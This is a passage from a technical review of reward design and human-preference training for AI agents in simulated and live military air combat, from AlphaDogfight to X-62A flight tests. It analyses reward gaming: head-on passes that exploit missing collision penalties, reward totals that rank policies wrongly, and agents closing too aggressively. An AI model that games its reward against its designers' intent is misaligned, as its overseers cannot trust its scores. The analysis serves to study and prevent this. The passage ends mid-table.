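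### How the Trials scored a dogfight

DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, ran the AlphaDogfight Trials from September 2019 to August 2020 to find out whether AI could learn to dogfight. The eight teams ranged from a four-person firm to major defence contractors, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). *AlphaDogfight Trials*, by DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), describes the simulator, which Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory built. Each program flew an F-16 armed only with a gun against one other F-16.

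The runner-up's developers at Lockheed Martin set out the rules in detail (Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*). An aircraft damages its opponent whenever the opponent is 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a cone 2 degrees wide that extends from the attacker's nose. If d is the distance in feet, then

damage per second = (3000 − d) / 2500

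Damage is 0.2 at 2,500 feet, 0.8 at 1,000 feet and 1 at 500 feet, and drops to zero at closer range. The simulator does not model individual shells, so keeping the opponent in the cone within range is enough to cause damage. A fight ends when either aircraft runs out of health, and an aircraft that descends below 1,000 feet loses. If both survive for 300 seconds, the fight is a draw.

The rules that Pope and colleagues list contain no penalty for a collision or near miss. The fight also stopped as soon as the opponent's health reached zero, so debris could not harm the winner.

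A head-on attack was attractive because a single pass could win the fight. If two aircraft fly straight at each other, each at 600 feet per second, they cross the firing zone in about 2.1 seconds, during which the damage rate averages 0.5. An aircraft that holds its aim throughout therefore inflicts 1.04 points of damage, just enough to win if full health is 1. The opponent can inflict the same damage, so the aircraft that aims slightly better wins.

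Pilots traditionally try to get behind an opponent because an attacker there scores at the same rate and takes no fire. But getting there takes time, and the opponent may shoot first.

### Lockheed Martin's rewards

Damage occurred too rarely to train a policy from scratch on that reward alone, so Pope and colleagues used reward shaping, with advice from fighter pilots. They trained three separate policies, then a fourth that chose among them ten times a second.

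The control-zone policy earned reward for getting behind the opponent. The other two, the aggressive and conservative shooters, earned it for pointing at the opponent from any direction. Pope and colleagues report that both shooters learned to attack from all sides, including head on.

The main difference is in one term of the reward. Let θ be the angle in degrees between the aircraft's nose and the opponent, so that θ = 0 means pointing straight at it. When the control-zone policy is well behind its opponent, the term is approximately

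1 − θ/180

When it is well in front of its opponent, the term is about −1, whichever way it points. The shooters' version is

−(θ/180)^(4/9)

and does not depend on which side of the opponent they are on. The table gives the values for four positions.

| Position | Control-zone policy | Shooters |
|---|---|---|
| Behind the opponent, pointing at it | 1 | 0 |
| Beside the opponent, pointing at it | 0 | 0 |
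| Head on, both pointing at each other | −1 | 0 |
| Opponent behind, pointing at the aircraft | −1 | −1 |

For the control-zone policy, meeting an opponent head on is as bad as having it directly behind. The shooters can get the best possible value, zero, from any side. The exponent 4/9 also makes the last few degrees of aiming important, since the penalty is 0.28 at 10 degrees and still 0.10 at 1 degree.

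All three policies also received a reward for holding the opponent in the firing cone and a penalty when the opponent did the same to them. For the conservative shooter, each was worth 3 points across most firing distances. In a head-on pass with both aircraft on target, the two cancel out. If the shooter turns 90 degrees away while the opponent is still on target, it takes the 3-point penalty and loses another 0.7 for aiming badly, so it does better to keep pointing at the opponent. If the opponent's aim slips, the shooter gains 3 points at every step.

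The aggressive shooter's reward for a hit rose from about 2.2 points at 2,700 feet to 3.7 at 1,200 feet, which encouraged it to move in close. Its penalty for being hit also rose at short range.

The remaining reward terms did little to discourage a head-on attack. All three policies lost up to 4 points for flying too low. Only the control-zone policy earned reward for closing in from behind, and only it lost points for getting too close. That penalty applied only behind the opponent and was meant to stop the aircraft from overshooting. None of the three rewards specifically penalised near-collisions between aircraft approaching nose to nose.

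Attacking from behind could still earn the shooters more over a whole fight, because they would score hits without taking any. But they got no intermediate reward for manoeuvring behind the opponent, and they had little practice at it. Pope and colleagues started every shooter training fight with one aircraft already in the other's firing zone, whereas half of the control-zone policy's fights started from random positions. The starting positions may therefore explain part of the difference in behaviour, and no experiment tested their effect separately from the reward's.

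Reward shaping did seem to help the fourth policy, which chose among the other three. In 300 test fights, a version trained only on the rewards and penalties for hits won 91 more fights than it lost. Two versions that also had the aiming and altitude terms won 119 and 126 more than they lost. The mix of starting positions differed slightly, so this isn't a clean comparison either.

DeMay and colleagues were warier of shaped rewards, warning that they often encourage behaviour that is unintended or "not in the spirit of the game". They trained their practice opponents mainly through tasks that gradually became harder and fights against earlier versions of the same program.

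### Heron's head-on passes

The winner came from Heron Systems, a small company in Maryland. The Center for Public Integrity reported in August 2020 that Heron's program turned towards its opponent at the start of each fight, flew directly at it while firing and veered away at the last moment. It scored 213 kills against other programs and lost 16 times.

In training, US pilots normally may not come within 500 feet of each other or face off directly. The limit prevents accidents and also reflects a danger in real combat, where a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the wreckage.

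Heron beat Lockheed Martin's program in the final by 16 kills to 4. Lockheed's program scored 7% more shots, but from farther away, so each did less damage. It tended to stop attacking at about 800 feet to prepare for the next pass, while Heron's kept attacking. Many of the fights ended with Heron's aircraft almost out of health.

In the earlier example of a head-on pass, an aircraft that stops firing at 800 feet, 300 feet before the end of the firing zone, inflicts 0.81 points of damage instead of 1.04, a loss of nearly a quarter. If it continues to 500 feet, it has very little room to escape. At that closing speed the aircraft meet 0.4 seconds later, and even a turn at nine times the force of gravity would move one of them only about 25 feet in that time.

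Pope and colleagues suspect that their program broke off early because they had trained it with ten times the normal health, which made a single pass less decisive. The program's inputs also didn't include the opponent's remaining health, so it could break off when it was close to winning.

Lockheed's reward formula suggests another cause. For the conservative shooter, the reward for a hit falls from about 2.9 points at 1,200 feet to 0.05 at 800 feet, although the damage in the simulator rises from 0.72 to 0.88 per second. The reward for the policy that chose between the three dropped in the same way. The program therefore had almost no reason to take some of the most damaging shots in the contest. This may have made the program safer to fly near, but the reward matched the official scoring poorly.

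Heron's program then fought an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a weapons school graduate with more than 2,000 flying hours, and won all five fights without being hit. At first Banger followed Air Force training rules, including the 500-foot limit, which the program did not have to obey (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*). He lasted longer in each fight, and in the last one he used hard turns to avoid the early passes.

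The result against Banger is weak evidence for Heron's tactic in particular, because Lockheed's program also beat a weapons school graduate 5–0. The programs also had the advantage of receiving the exact position, speed and orientation of both aircraft, while the pilot had to follow the fight through a virtual-reality headset. But Banger could make turns in the simulator that would be physically punishing in a real cockpit.

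### A gamed score or a sound tactic?

Heron's program arguably gamed its reward, because it won partly by taking risks that the scoring left out. A real aircraft that destroys its opponent at 500 feet may hit the wreckage a fraction of a second later. The program also depended on information that it would not have in a real fight. Aviation Today (2020) reported that the contest's co-host, a weapons school graduate, called its aim "superhuman" but pointed out that nobody has perfect information in combat. DARPA's programme manager, Dan Javorsek, told viewers that the programs might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact", according to The Next Web. If so, they were exploiting the simulator, like the box-riding agents in hide-and-seek, as well as the scoring.

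The tactic can be defended, first, because it matched what Heron's engineers said they wanted. Ben Bell, a senior engineer there, said that the program gave equal weight to damaging the opponent and limiting its own risk, and that it would take a 51% chance of a kill in a head-on pass (Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*). He added that engineers could make the program more cautious, and that a tactic that frightens pilots may still work. The 500-foot limit is also a training rule that does not apply in real combat.

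An uncrewed aircraft may be cheap enough to risk. Peter Singer, an expert on military robotics, suggested to the Center for Public Integrity that AI aircraft could draw enemy fire away from human pilots. Janes reported that after the contest, Heron sought a larger part in Skyborg, the US Air Force's project for drones it can afford to lose. The company therefore saw a use for its program there, but it may not have trained the program for such a drone.

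How much an aircraft is worth makes a large difference. Let v be the value of one's own aircraft, measured in enemy aircraft, and let c be the share of kills in which the winner is also lost to a collision or debris. On Heron's record, the net gain is

213 − v × (16 + 213c)

If the two aircraft are worth the same, v is 1 and the tactic is worthwhile unless c exceeds 92%. If a crewed aircraft is worth five enemy aircraft, the limit falls to about 12%. For a drone worth a quarter of an enemy aircraft, the tactic would be worthwhile even if the drone were lost every time it won. These are only break-even points, and a more careful tactic might do better. They also depend on Heron's 213 kills carrying over to real combat, where aiming would be harder.

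Two tests would help settle the question. One is to run the same policy in a simulator with collisions, debris, noisy sensors and a realistic gun. If it loses most of its fights, its success depended on what the original simulator left out. The other is to retrain it with a penalty for losing its own aircraft equal to the aircraft's value. If it still flies head on, the tactic is probably sound. Neither DeMay and colleagues nor Pope and colleagues report such a test, though DARPA's follow-on programme later moved to real aircraft.

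The two parts of the tactic should probably be judged separately. Shooting head on is a reasonable way to exploit very accurate aim, and the scoring rewarded it. GTRI (2020), the Georgia Tech institute that entered a rival program, called such shots difficult and saw them as a sign of the program's skill. Holding course until a collision is barely avoidable looks much more like gaming, unless the aircraft's owner has decided that it is expendable. The teams were never asked to assume that, and the contest's stated purpose was to win the trust of pilots who would one day fly alongside such programs.

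### No points for ramming

A designer can deal with a dangerous tactic by not rewarding it. *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Dogfight* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone trained at the Harbin Institute of Technology to chase an aircraft, keep it in its sights for five seconds and launch its only missile. The drone earned 800 points if the missile hit, but nothing for bringing the opponent down by ramming. At every step it lost points for being far from the opponent and pointing away from it. It also lost 6 points for launching the missile and 4 for flying too high or too low.

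Li and colleagues report that the trained drone could bring down its opponent by ramming it or with the missile, and that the missile earned more. Their rule made ramming less rewarding but did not eliminate it, possibly because ramming carried no penalty of its own. If ramming ended the run, it also stopped the deductions for distance and aim. At a distance of 2,000 units, for example, the distance term alone deducts 0.2 points per step, or 200 points over 1,000 steps.

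The best version of their method hit the target with its missile in every test against opponents flying straight or weaving, and in 96.5% of tests against a circling opponent. The ramming rule does not fully explain these results, because the drone also learned by imitating 20 successful demonstrations. The researchers did not train a version that earned points for ramming, so the size of the rule's effect is unknown.

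The rest of the reward had a different problem. These are the results against the circling opponent for three of the methods they compared:

| Training method | Missile hit rate | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' method | 96.5% | −1,187 |
| DSAC-v2, a standard RL algorithm | 0% | −1,198 |
| Copying the demonstrations | 65.0% | −3,055 |

The policy trained with DSAC-v2 never hit the target, yet it scored almost as well as the best policy and far better than the copied policy, which hit the target in 65% of tests. The DSAC-v2 policy followed the opponent closely, which kept its deductions small, while the copied policy sometimes lost control and received very large ones. If the true objective is to hit the target with a missile, total reward ranks these two policies in the wrong order, which is the kind of reversal that Skalse and colleagues use to define a gameable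 reward.

### Individual and team rewards

When a side has more than one aircraft, a reward can also go wrong by treating each aircraft separately. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2026) summarises work at Brazil's Instituto Tecnológico de Aeronáutica on missile combat between two pairs of F-16s. The opponents start 20 to 60 nautical miles apart, too far apart to see each other. The policy chooses each aircraft's heading and speed during the engagement, while hand-written software handles other jobs such as collision avoidance.

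In early tests, the researchers rewarded each aircraft for getting close to an opponent or for gaining an angular advantage of its own, which means pointing at an opponent that is pointing away. The aircraft pursued conflicting goals and left their formation uncovered. The researchers then replaced these individual rewards with one for the whole team. For each pairing of a friendly aircraft with an enemy, the main term is

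(angle by which the enemy points away from the friendly aircraft − angle by which the friendly aircraft points away from the enemy) / 180

The reward averages this over all four pairings. A second term adds a bonus for being faster than the nearest opponent, but only when the angle is favourable.

Suppose the leader can gain an advantage of 0.8 over both enemies by breaking away, but this leaves its wingman at −0.6 against both. If they stay together, each has an advantage of 0.3. A leader rewarded for its own angle therefore scores more by breaking away. Under a team reward it scores more by staying, because breaking away lowers the team average from 0.3 to 0.1.

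Brazilian Air Force pilots watched recordings of policies trained with the team reward. They recognised mutual support and coordinated manoeuvres from their own training, although nobody had programmed these behaviours. But the comparison with individual rewards was qualitative, and Dantas and colleagues say it was "not a controlled ablation", meaning an experiment that changes only one thing. They give no figures for how often policies trained with either reward left the formation uncovered. In one of their two main set-ups, both friendly aircraft shared a single policy and a view of the whole scene, which may have helped them to cooperate.

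All the fights were at a constant altitude, against opponents that followed fixed rules. The team reward is still a stand-in for winning, because it measures angles and speeds and has no term for shooting down an enemy or losing an aircraft. Dantas and colleagues report the rewards and the length of the fights, but a fight ended when either side lost an aircraft, so these figures don't directly measure how often the learned policies won. They plan to add the probability of a kill to the reward.

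## Human preferences as the reward for jets, drones and unmanned boats

Very little public research uses human feedback to train platforms of military interest. The three main studies cover a fast jet, an acrobatic drone and a swarm of unmanned boats. A computer program acted as the judge in the jet and boat studies, and the person who had written the drone's original reward did so in the drone study. None used the judgments of military pilots or naval operators.

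### A reward that engineers can read

Experienced pilots can recognise good flying but can't always explain what makes it good. In *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) proposed learning a reward from pilots' comparisons in a form that engineers could check. Their reward model is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the aircraft, such as whether its altitude is below 50. The answers lead to a leaf, an end point with a fixed reward.

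They tested the idea on a simulated jet with three tasks, each lasting 20 to 25 seconds: following an aircraft on a straight path, chasing one that flies erratically, and approaching a runway. The preferences came from a program that picked whichever flight scored higher on a hand-written formula. For each task, it made 1,000 comparisons among 200 flights.

The method first gives every flight a total score that fits the comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry formula. It divides each total equally among the flight's time steps. A leaf's reward is the average score of all the time steps that end up in it. Suppose three flights of 20 steps have totals of −10, −20 and −40, or −0.5, −1 and −2 per step. A leaf that contains 4 steps from the first flight, 2 from the second and 4 from the third has a reward of

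(4 × −0.5 + 2 × −1 + 4 × −2) / 10 = −1.2

To choose the questions, the program starts with a single leaf. It tries splitting on each of 30 measurements at every possible threshold and keeps the one that leaves the fewest comparisons wrongly predicted. It repeats this until no single split helps or the tree has 100 leaves, then removes questions that improve the predictions too little to justify a larger tree. It rebuilds the tree from scratch after every new flight. The final trees had around 20 leaves.

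The table shows how much performance the tree lost compared with a neural network. A value of 0 means the jet scored as well on the judge's formula as when that formula was its reward, and 1 means it flew no better than at random. Each figure is the median of ten runs.

| Task | Neural network | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Following | 0.000 | 0.120 |
| Chasing | −0.030 | 0.040 |
| Landing | 0.014 | 0.050 |

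The tree's loss was small in every task except following. The negative value means that the learned reward worked slightly better than the formula, perhaps because it gave more helpful guidance along the way. In following and landing, the tree predicted the judge's comparisons more accurately than the neural network, yet the jet flew worse with the tree's reward. As in the experiments of Tien and colleagues, accuracy on comparisons was a poor guide to the quality of the policy.

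### Finding a mistake in the tree

Bewley and colleagues examined their best tree for the chasing task, which had 17 leaves. The judge's formula favoured staying 20 units from the other aircraft, keeping it in view, flying upright and never dropping below an altitude of 50. The tree had learned the altitude limit, and the jet broke it in only 8 of 500 flights. But the tree's lowest distance threshold was 43.3, so it had not learned that 20 was ideal. If only distance differed, it would give the same reward for flying 20 units away as for nearly hitting the other aircraft.

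One leaf had a reward that was clearly too high. It contained a single time step, in which the jet was more than 73 units from its target, but that step came from one of the best flights. The method divides a flight's score equally among its steps, so this bad step received a high score. A policy that stayed in this leaf would receive a high reward for being far from the target. The jet apparently didn't exploit the mistake, because it flew slightly better with this tree than with the judge's own formula.

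An engineer can trace such a leaf to the flight that caused it and correct it before further training. Tracing can also confirm that a reward is sound. For example, the low reward for flying below the altitude limit came from four flights. The judge had compared these 49 times with flights that visited the neighbouring leaf, above the limit, and had preferred the other flight every time. Tracing a reward in this way is much harder with a neural network.

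The judge could answer about 20% of comparisons wrongly before performance dropped significantly. These errors were random, but a real pilot's errors might all favour the same kind of flying. Bewley and colleagues leave tests with real experts to future work.

### Five reward models for one drone

In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) used a human judge to train a four-rotor drone in simulation to fly powerloops, which are repeated vertical loops. The judge saw 1,064 pairs of clips, each 1.25 seconds long, and gave a usable answer for 1,000. Training and judging together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. They then flew the results on a real drone.

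Their reward came from an ensemble, a group of five neural networks trained on the same comparisons. Such networks tend to agree on familiar behaviour and differ on unfamiliar behaviour, so the spread of their predictions gives a rough measure of uncertainty. Let m_A and m_B be the average predicted totals for two clips, and let s_A and s_B be the spreads. The predicted preference is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

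where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If the averages are 2.0 and 1.5 and the spreads are 0.3 and 0.4, the probability is Φ(1), or 0.84. With spreads four times as large, it falls to 0.60. The Bradley–Terry formula would give 0.62 in both cases. The spread is only a relative guide, because training also pushes its average towards a fixed target to stop the five networks from becoming identical.

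The drone also earned a random bonus that averaged about 0.8 times the spread. This encouraged it to try behaviour that the networks could not yet score reliably, which the judge could then compare. The bonus is risky if no more comparisons follow, because it raises uncertain scores that may already be wrong. Before each round of refitting, the researchers reset the network that did worst on the newest comparisons, to keep the ensemble useful.

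They tested these changes with a program as the judge, which compared clips using the hand-written reward. Policies trained with the full method averaged 382 on that reward, compared with 239 for a standard preference method and 432 for training on the reward directly. A version with the bonus but no resets averaged 154. Each average comes from three training runs that varied widely, so the ranking is uncertain.

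### How often the hand-written reward agreed with its author

The human judge preferred the clip with the higher hand-written reward in 561 of 924 comparisons, or 60.7%, leaving out ties. Random choices would match the reward half the time. The judge had written the reward, so unfamiliarity with the task can't explain the disagreement. Merk and colleagues conclude that the reward missed qualities such as smoothness and timing.

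That is probably part of the explanation, but the figure may make the formula look worse than it is. The program chose at least a third of the pairs because the five networks disagreed about them, and these were probably harder to judge than average. The researchers also didn't report showing the judge the same pair twice, so some of the disagreement may come from inconsistent answers.

The policies then flew a real 220-gram drone without further training. One had been trained on the hand-written reward, two on the program's comparisons and one on the human's, and all four performed repeated powerloops. The researchers also trained a policy to fly a vertical figure of eight from human comparisons alone, and the real drone flew that too.

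Merk and colleagues report no reward gaming, but their test of the human-trained policy would not have caught every kind. The judge also chose which version of that policy to fly, so a trick that fooled the judge during training could have passed the final selection. The judge could see the shape of a loop but not the drone's energy use or exact rotation rates, and how the loop looked depended on the camera angle. An ensemble offers little protection, because if the judge makes the same mistake every time, all five networks learn it and agree.

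### Grading boats one at a time

A judge may see that a swarm did badly, but the reward model may not learn from that verdict which member was at fault. *Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) addressed this problem in a simulation of five unmanned boats defending an island against five faster attackers. One of the lead authors is at the Korea Military Academy.

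In their method, the judge labels each boat good or poor after a run. The program pairs every good boat with every poor one and treats each pair as a comparison that the good boat won. A run with three good boats and two poor ones yields six comparisons, while a run with five poor boats yields none.

The reward model learns from these pairs to score each boat based on its own track and the other boats' tracks. At the end of a run, the program adds the five scores, multiplies the sum by a weight λ and adds the result to the original reward for defending the island. The researchers fine-tuned an existing policy on the combined reward.

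ChatGPT wrote the script that labelled 10,000 runs for each reward model. The script applied one of three rules: stay inside a circle, don't cross another boat's path dangerously, or take one attacker each. Grading individual boats helped most with the second rule. The reward model then predicted the script's preference labels with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 80.6% when the script graded the whole team. The same script measured how well the fine-tuned boats followed each rule.

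| Rule | Rule followed, before and after | Island defended, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stay inside the circle | 67.7% → 72.4% | 85.3% → 84.7% |
| Don't cross paths | 38.6% → 45.0% | 85.3% → 89.5% |
| One attacker each | 51.6% → 59.9% | 85.3% → 88.7% |

The boats improved only modestly at following the rules, but with a carefully chosen λ they did so with almost no loss in the main task, and sometimes with better defence. Defence stayed fairly stable with λ at 5 or below. At 25 or above, the success rate fell to zero for both rules shown in the paper, with the boats losing the island every time even as they got better at staying inside the circle.

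An engineer would notice this failure immediately, but it shows how a preference for tidy behaviour can displace the mission when the two conflict. More puzzlingly, as λ increased, the boats followed the rule of one attacker each more often at first and then less often, even though training put more weight on it. This looks like over-optimisation of the reward model, but Kim and colleagues link it to how following this rule usually goes with success in the main task. They do not report the reward model's scores at high λ, which would help to settle the question.

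### Other sources of feedback

Some newer work uses an operator's corrections instead of comparisons between clips. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deployable Vision-driven UAV River Navigation via Human-in-the-loop Preference Alignment*, trained a camera-guided drone to follow a river while a person watched and overrode bad actions. The system treated each override as a preference for the person's action over the one the drone had proposed. It used these preferences to adjust the policy directly and to train a reward model for moments without an override.

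After five supervised runs in simulation, this combination earned more reward than the other methods tested. On the real drone, the person intervened less as training went on. This suggests that the drone flew better, although an overseer can only correct mistakes they notice in time.

A "preference-based" method for air combat does not necessarily use human judgments. In *A preference-based Reinforcement Learning method of maneuver decision-making in air combat*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) derive preferences by comparing the totals of rewards that the simulator gives only occasionally, then use these preferences to adjust the weights of more frequent rewards. This may make learning faster, but it adds no human judgment of what a good fight looks like.

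In civil aviation, the developers of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, used the preferences of real experts to balance competing objectives, according to *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences* (2019). Military programmes may have done similar work without publishing it.

### Expert judges are scarce

Recordings of expert flying are hard to get, even for an aircraft manufacturer. In *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning*, Cilan, Demir and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to fly simulated aerobatics at Turkish Aerospace. They obtained only one test-pilot recording of each manoeuvre, and rewarded the policy for matching its angles and speed. They also drew idealised versions of the manoeuvres by hand to remove the small irregularities in the pilots' flying.

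Comparing flights is easier than flying them but still takes time. A pilot would need about 11 hours to watch 1,000 pairs of 20-second flights, as in the jet study's following task. The boat study used 10,000 labelled runs of up to 300 seconds for each rule, and watching them at normal speed could take more than 800 hours per rule. A person could work faster from plots of the boats' tracks, but when a script does the labelling, most of the time a person would need goes unmeasured.

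Untrained judges are cheaper. In *GUIDE*, a project of Duke University and the US Army Research Laboratory, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) asked 50 adults with no training in the task to rate software agents continuously for ten minutes in simple search and pursuit games. Their feedback raised the agents' success rates by up to 30%. People who did better on tests of spatial reasoning and reaction time tended to train better agents.

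In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) found in the same data that people gave very different ratings to almost identical behaviour at different times, possibly because they expected more as the agents improved. The researchers therefore compared only ratings made within the same five seconds. They trained a separate reward model for each person and combined the 50 models' votes, which worked better than using one person's model. In the search and pursuit games, the combined votes also worked better than a reward that experts had written.

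A panel of pilots could also vote this way, and their disagreements might show where doctrine is unclear. But voting cancels only errors that differ between judges, so if every pilot watches the same misleading camera view, the panel may confidently agree on the wrong answer.

### What a clip leaves out

The preferences in the jet, drone and boat studies all concerned qualities visible in movement, such as altitude, smoothness and crossing paths. Whether a strike was lawful depends on facts that may not appear in a short clip, including who was near the target, what the commander knew and how much civilian harm they could have expected. A clip of an unlawful strike can therefore look identical to a clip of a lawful one.

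A simulator could give judges the missing facts after each run. The reward model would need those facts too, or it would have the same problem as the feeding robot's reward model, which had no information about the food. The simulator would also have to represent civilians realistically, which none of these studies attempted.

### Judges may reward what looks familiar

In the 2019 study of air traffic, the expert had to choose the policy that appeared more realistic. Realism is a sensible criterion for a model of ordinary traffic, but in combat training it would favour tactics that pilots already use. A pilot who applied the 500-foot training limit would probably have marked down Heron's head-on passes. Those low ratings might have prevented a case of reward gaming, but they might also have eliminated a tactic that works for an expendable drone.

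Familiar-looking behaviour can also be less useful than it seems. Dantas and colleagues used a neural network to generate more flights from 30 recordings of a pilot flying a ground-attack manoeuvre in a simulator. Experts reviewed the generated flights. Adding these flights to the training data made every model with a full set of flight measurements worse at predicting the pilot's control inputs.

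The Brazilian pilots who recognised their own tactics in simulated missile combat were also judging appearance, but they commented after training, so their comments did not affect the reward. Researchers could measure a bias towards familiar tactics by asking pilots to compare the same fights twice, first without knowing who won and then with the result, but none of these studies did this.

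## Flight tests of AI-controlled fighters and the safety systems around them

Learned policies, which air combat programmes call agents, have been flying a real fighter since December 2022. The aircraft is the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified so that experimental software can fly it with safety pilots on board. Officials have reported no violations of training rules in its dogfights, but in two projects pilots described manoeuvres they had not wanted or expected.

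### From simulated opponents to a crewed F-16

A joint military team flew the X-62A 12 times between 1 and 16 December 2022, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. Agents from the Air Force Research Laboratory fought a simulated opponent beyond visual range, and agents from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which had run the AlphaDogfight Trials, fought simulated opponents at close range. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), programme manager Ryan Hefron reported no major problems but some differences from the simulator's results.

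The Air Force test pilot Search (2025) explains in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* that the X-62A gave these agents their opponent's position and motion directly, so they did not have to find the opponent themselves. This information may amount to fewer than 100 numbers, whereas a combat aircraft's sensors can produce megabits of data per second, some of it wrong.

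In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and finished with nose-to-nose engagements in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart. Hefron would not tell Air & Space Forces Magazine who won, because the result is classified (*First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*).

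Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the safety pilots never had to switch the agent off during the dogfights. DARPA also announced that the agents had broken none of the training rules, which cover safety and ethical norms. The Debrief's *DARPA’s Groundbreaking “ACE” Program and X-62A Becomes First AI-Controlled Jet to Dogfight* attributes a fuller version of this statement to James Valpiani, commandant of the Test Pilot School. Valpiani also credited the aircraft's safety features with letting the team take more technical risk.

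### How much the clean record shows

According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024), the team developed ways to train the agents to follow rules on collision avoidance, weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire, and to test whether they did. This was necessary because the early simulations had left out some rules. Hefron told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they contained none on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure. Engineers added those rules before the live flights. The record is good evidence that agents can learn to respect the limits that engineers think to include.

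The test flights provide limited evidence about rare failures. DefenseScoop counts 21 flights from December 2022 to September 2023, although Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 21 flights before the dogfights began. If 21 similar flights had no violations, the true rate could still be as high as 13% of flights, at 95% confidence. That calculation also assumes the agent didn't change, but engineers updated the software overnight and changed more than 100,000 lines of code during the campaign, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*.

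The X-62A also has an automatic safety system from the 1990s that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a human, The Air Current reports. An agent that repeatedly headed for a limit could finish a flight without a violation because the system stopped it each time. Pilots did not use their own switch in the dogfights, according to the public accounts, but these give no count of automatic trips.

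### Closing too fast for a gunshot

The most specific public account of unwanted behaviour comes from Shield AI, a vendor that supplied some of the X-62A's agents and bought AlphaDogfight winner Heron Systems in 2021. Its *Autonomy for the World* describes these agents. The company trained them with RL in millions of simulated dogfights a day, against a league of increasingly capable opponents, then tested them in more detailed simulations and on the aircraft's hardware before any flight.

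A test engagement had to stop if the aircraft went below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. Shield AI also set targets for agents to win more than 90% of the engagements they started in an attacking position and lose less than 10% of those they started on the defensive. Other measures covered smooth control, efficient use of g and accurate gunnery.

In early test flights, pilots found that the agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to distance, and the engineers added it to training as a constraint. Shield AI reports immediate improvements in precision and safety but gives no figures.

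The company does not give the rule itself, but an invented one shows why it would help. Suppose an agent is 3,000 feet behind its opponent and closing at 400 feet per second. It reaches the 1,000-foot limit in five seconds, and if it reacts one second late, it is only 600 feet away. If it may instead close by at most a tenth of the remaining distance each second, it takes about 11 seconds to reach 1,000 feet, and reacting one second late brings it only about 100 feet closer.

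This may have been reward gaming. If the reward favoured quick kills and had no term for closing speed, a fast approach would have earned more than the steadier one pilots wanted. But Shield AI presents the episode as an example of simulation not exactly matching flight. The real aircraft may have responded more slowly than the simulated one, so that an approach well controlled in training became too fast in the air. Engineers could check by comparing closing speeds in simulation and in flight. If the agent closed just as fast in simulation, the reward had allowed it, and if not, the problem arose in the transfer to the real aircraft.

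Pilots' judgments shaped the training here without RLHF. An engineer turned a pilot's comment into a constraint by hand. That approach works when the pilot can state the problem as clearly as this one did.

### The Have Remy missile-evasion flights

In 2025 students at the Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on Have Remy, a project to train agents that evade missiles. According to Aerospace America, Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents and trained them in simplified simulations with randomly varied conditions, hoping that an agent that could cope with all the variations would also cope with the real aircraft. The best performers moved on to more detailed simulations, and at least five reached the final stage of about six live flights in the autumn.

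Before each test, the crew took off manually and picked an agent and a scenario on a tablet. The agent then flew the real aircraft against a simulated missile. The test ended when the agent dodged the missile, was hit or exceeded a safety limit. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports that the flights covered more than 100 test points and that training included billions of simulated missions. Neither account names the training method, though the simulated training suggests reinforcement learning.

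Most of the manoeuvres were familiar, such as rolling upside down and pulling, or weaving, but one was not. To turn left, a pilot normally banks left and pulls back on the stick, whereas the agent banked right and pushed it forward. This produced negative g, which lifted the crew out of their seats, and the turn ended in a dive. James Wang, a flight test engineer on board for some of the tests, called his flight "extremely nauseating".

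An agent that needs to go left and down might turn this way to save a fraction of a second. Pushing drives an aircraft towards its belly, which faces down and to the left after a bank to the right. Rolling 60 degrees right and pushing therefore sends the aircraft in the same direction as rolling 120 degrees left and pulling, with half the roll. The turn can't be as tight, though, because people and aircraft tolerate much less negative g than positive.

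### Gaming, novelty or transfer error?

The turn could be a useful new tactic, the result of a flawed reward or simulator, or a mistake that appeared only in flight. Aerospace America does not report whether the aircraft evaded the missile. The participants wanted to know whether behaviour learned in simulation carried over to the aircraft, and they concluded that it did. They stressed that they were not measuring evasion, since some of the missiles were impossible to avoid.

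Two tests would distinguish between most of the explanations: replaying the same starting conditions in the training simulator, and flying the recorded manoeuvre against a more accurate model of the missile.

| Explanation | Replay in the training simulator | Result against a better missile model |
|---|---|---|
| Useful new tactic | Same turn, high reward | The aircraft escapes |
| Flaw in the simulated missile | Same turn, high reward | The missile hits |
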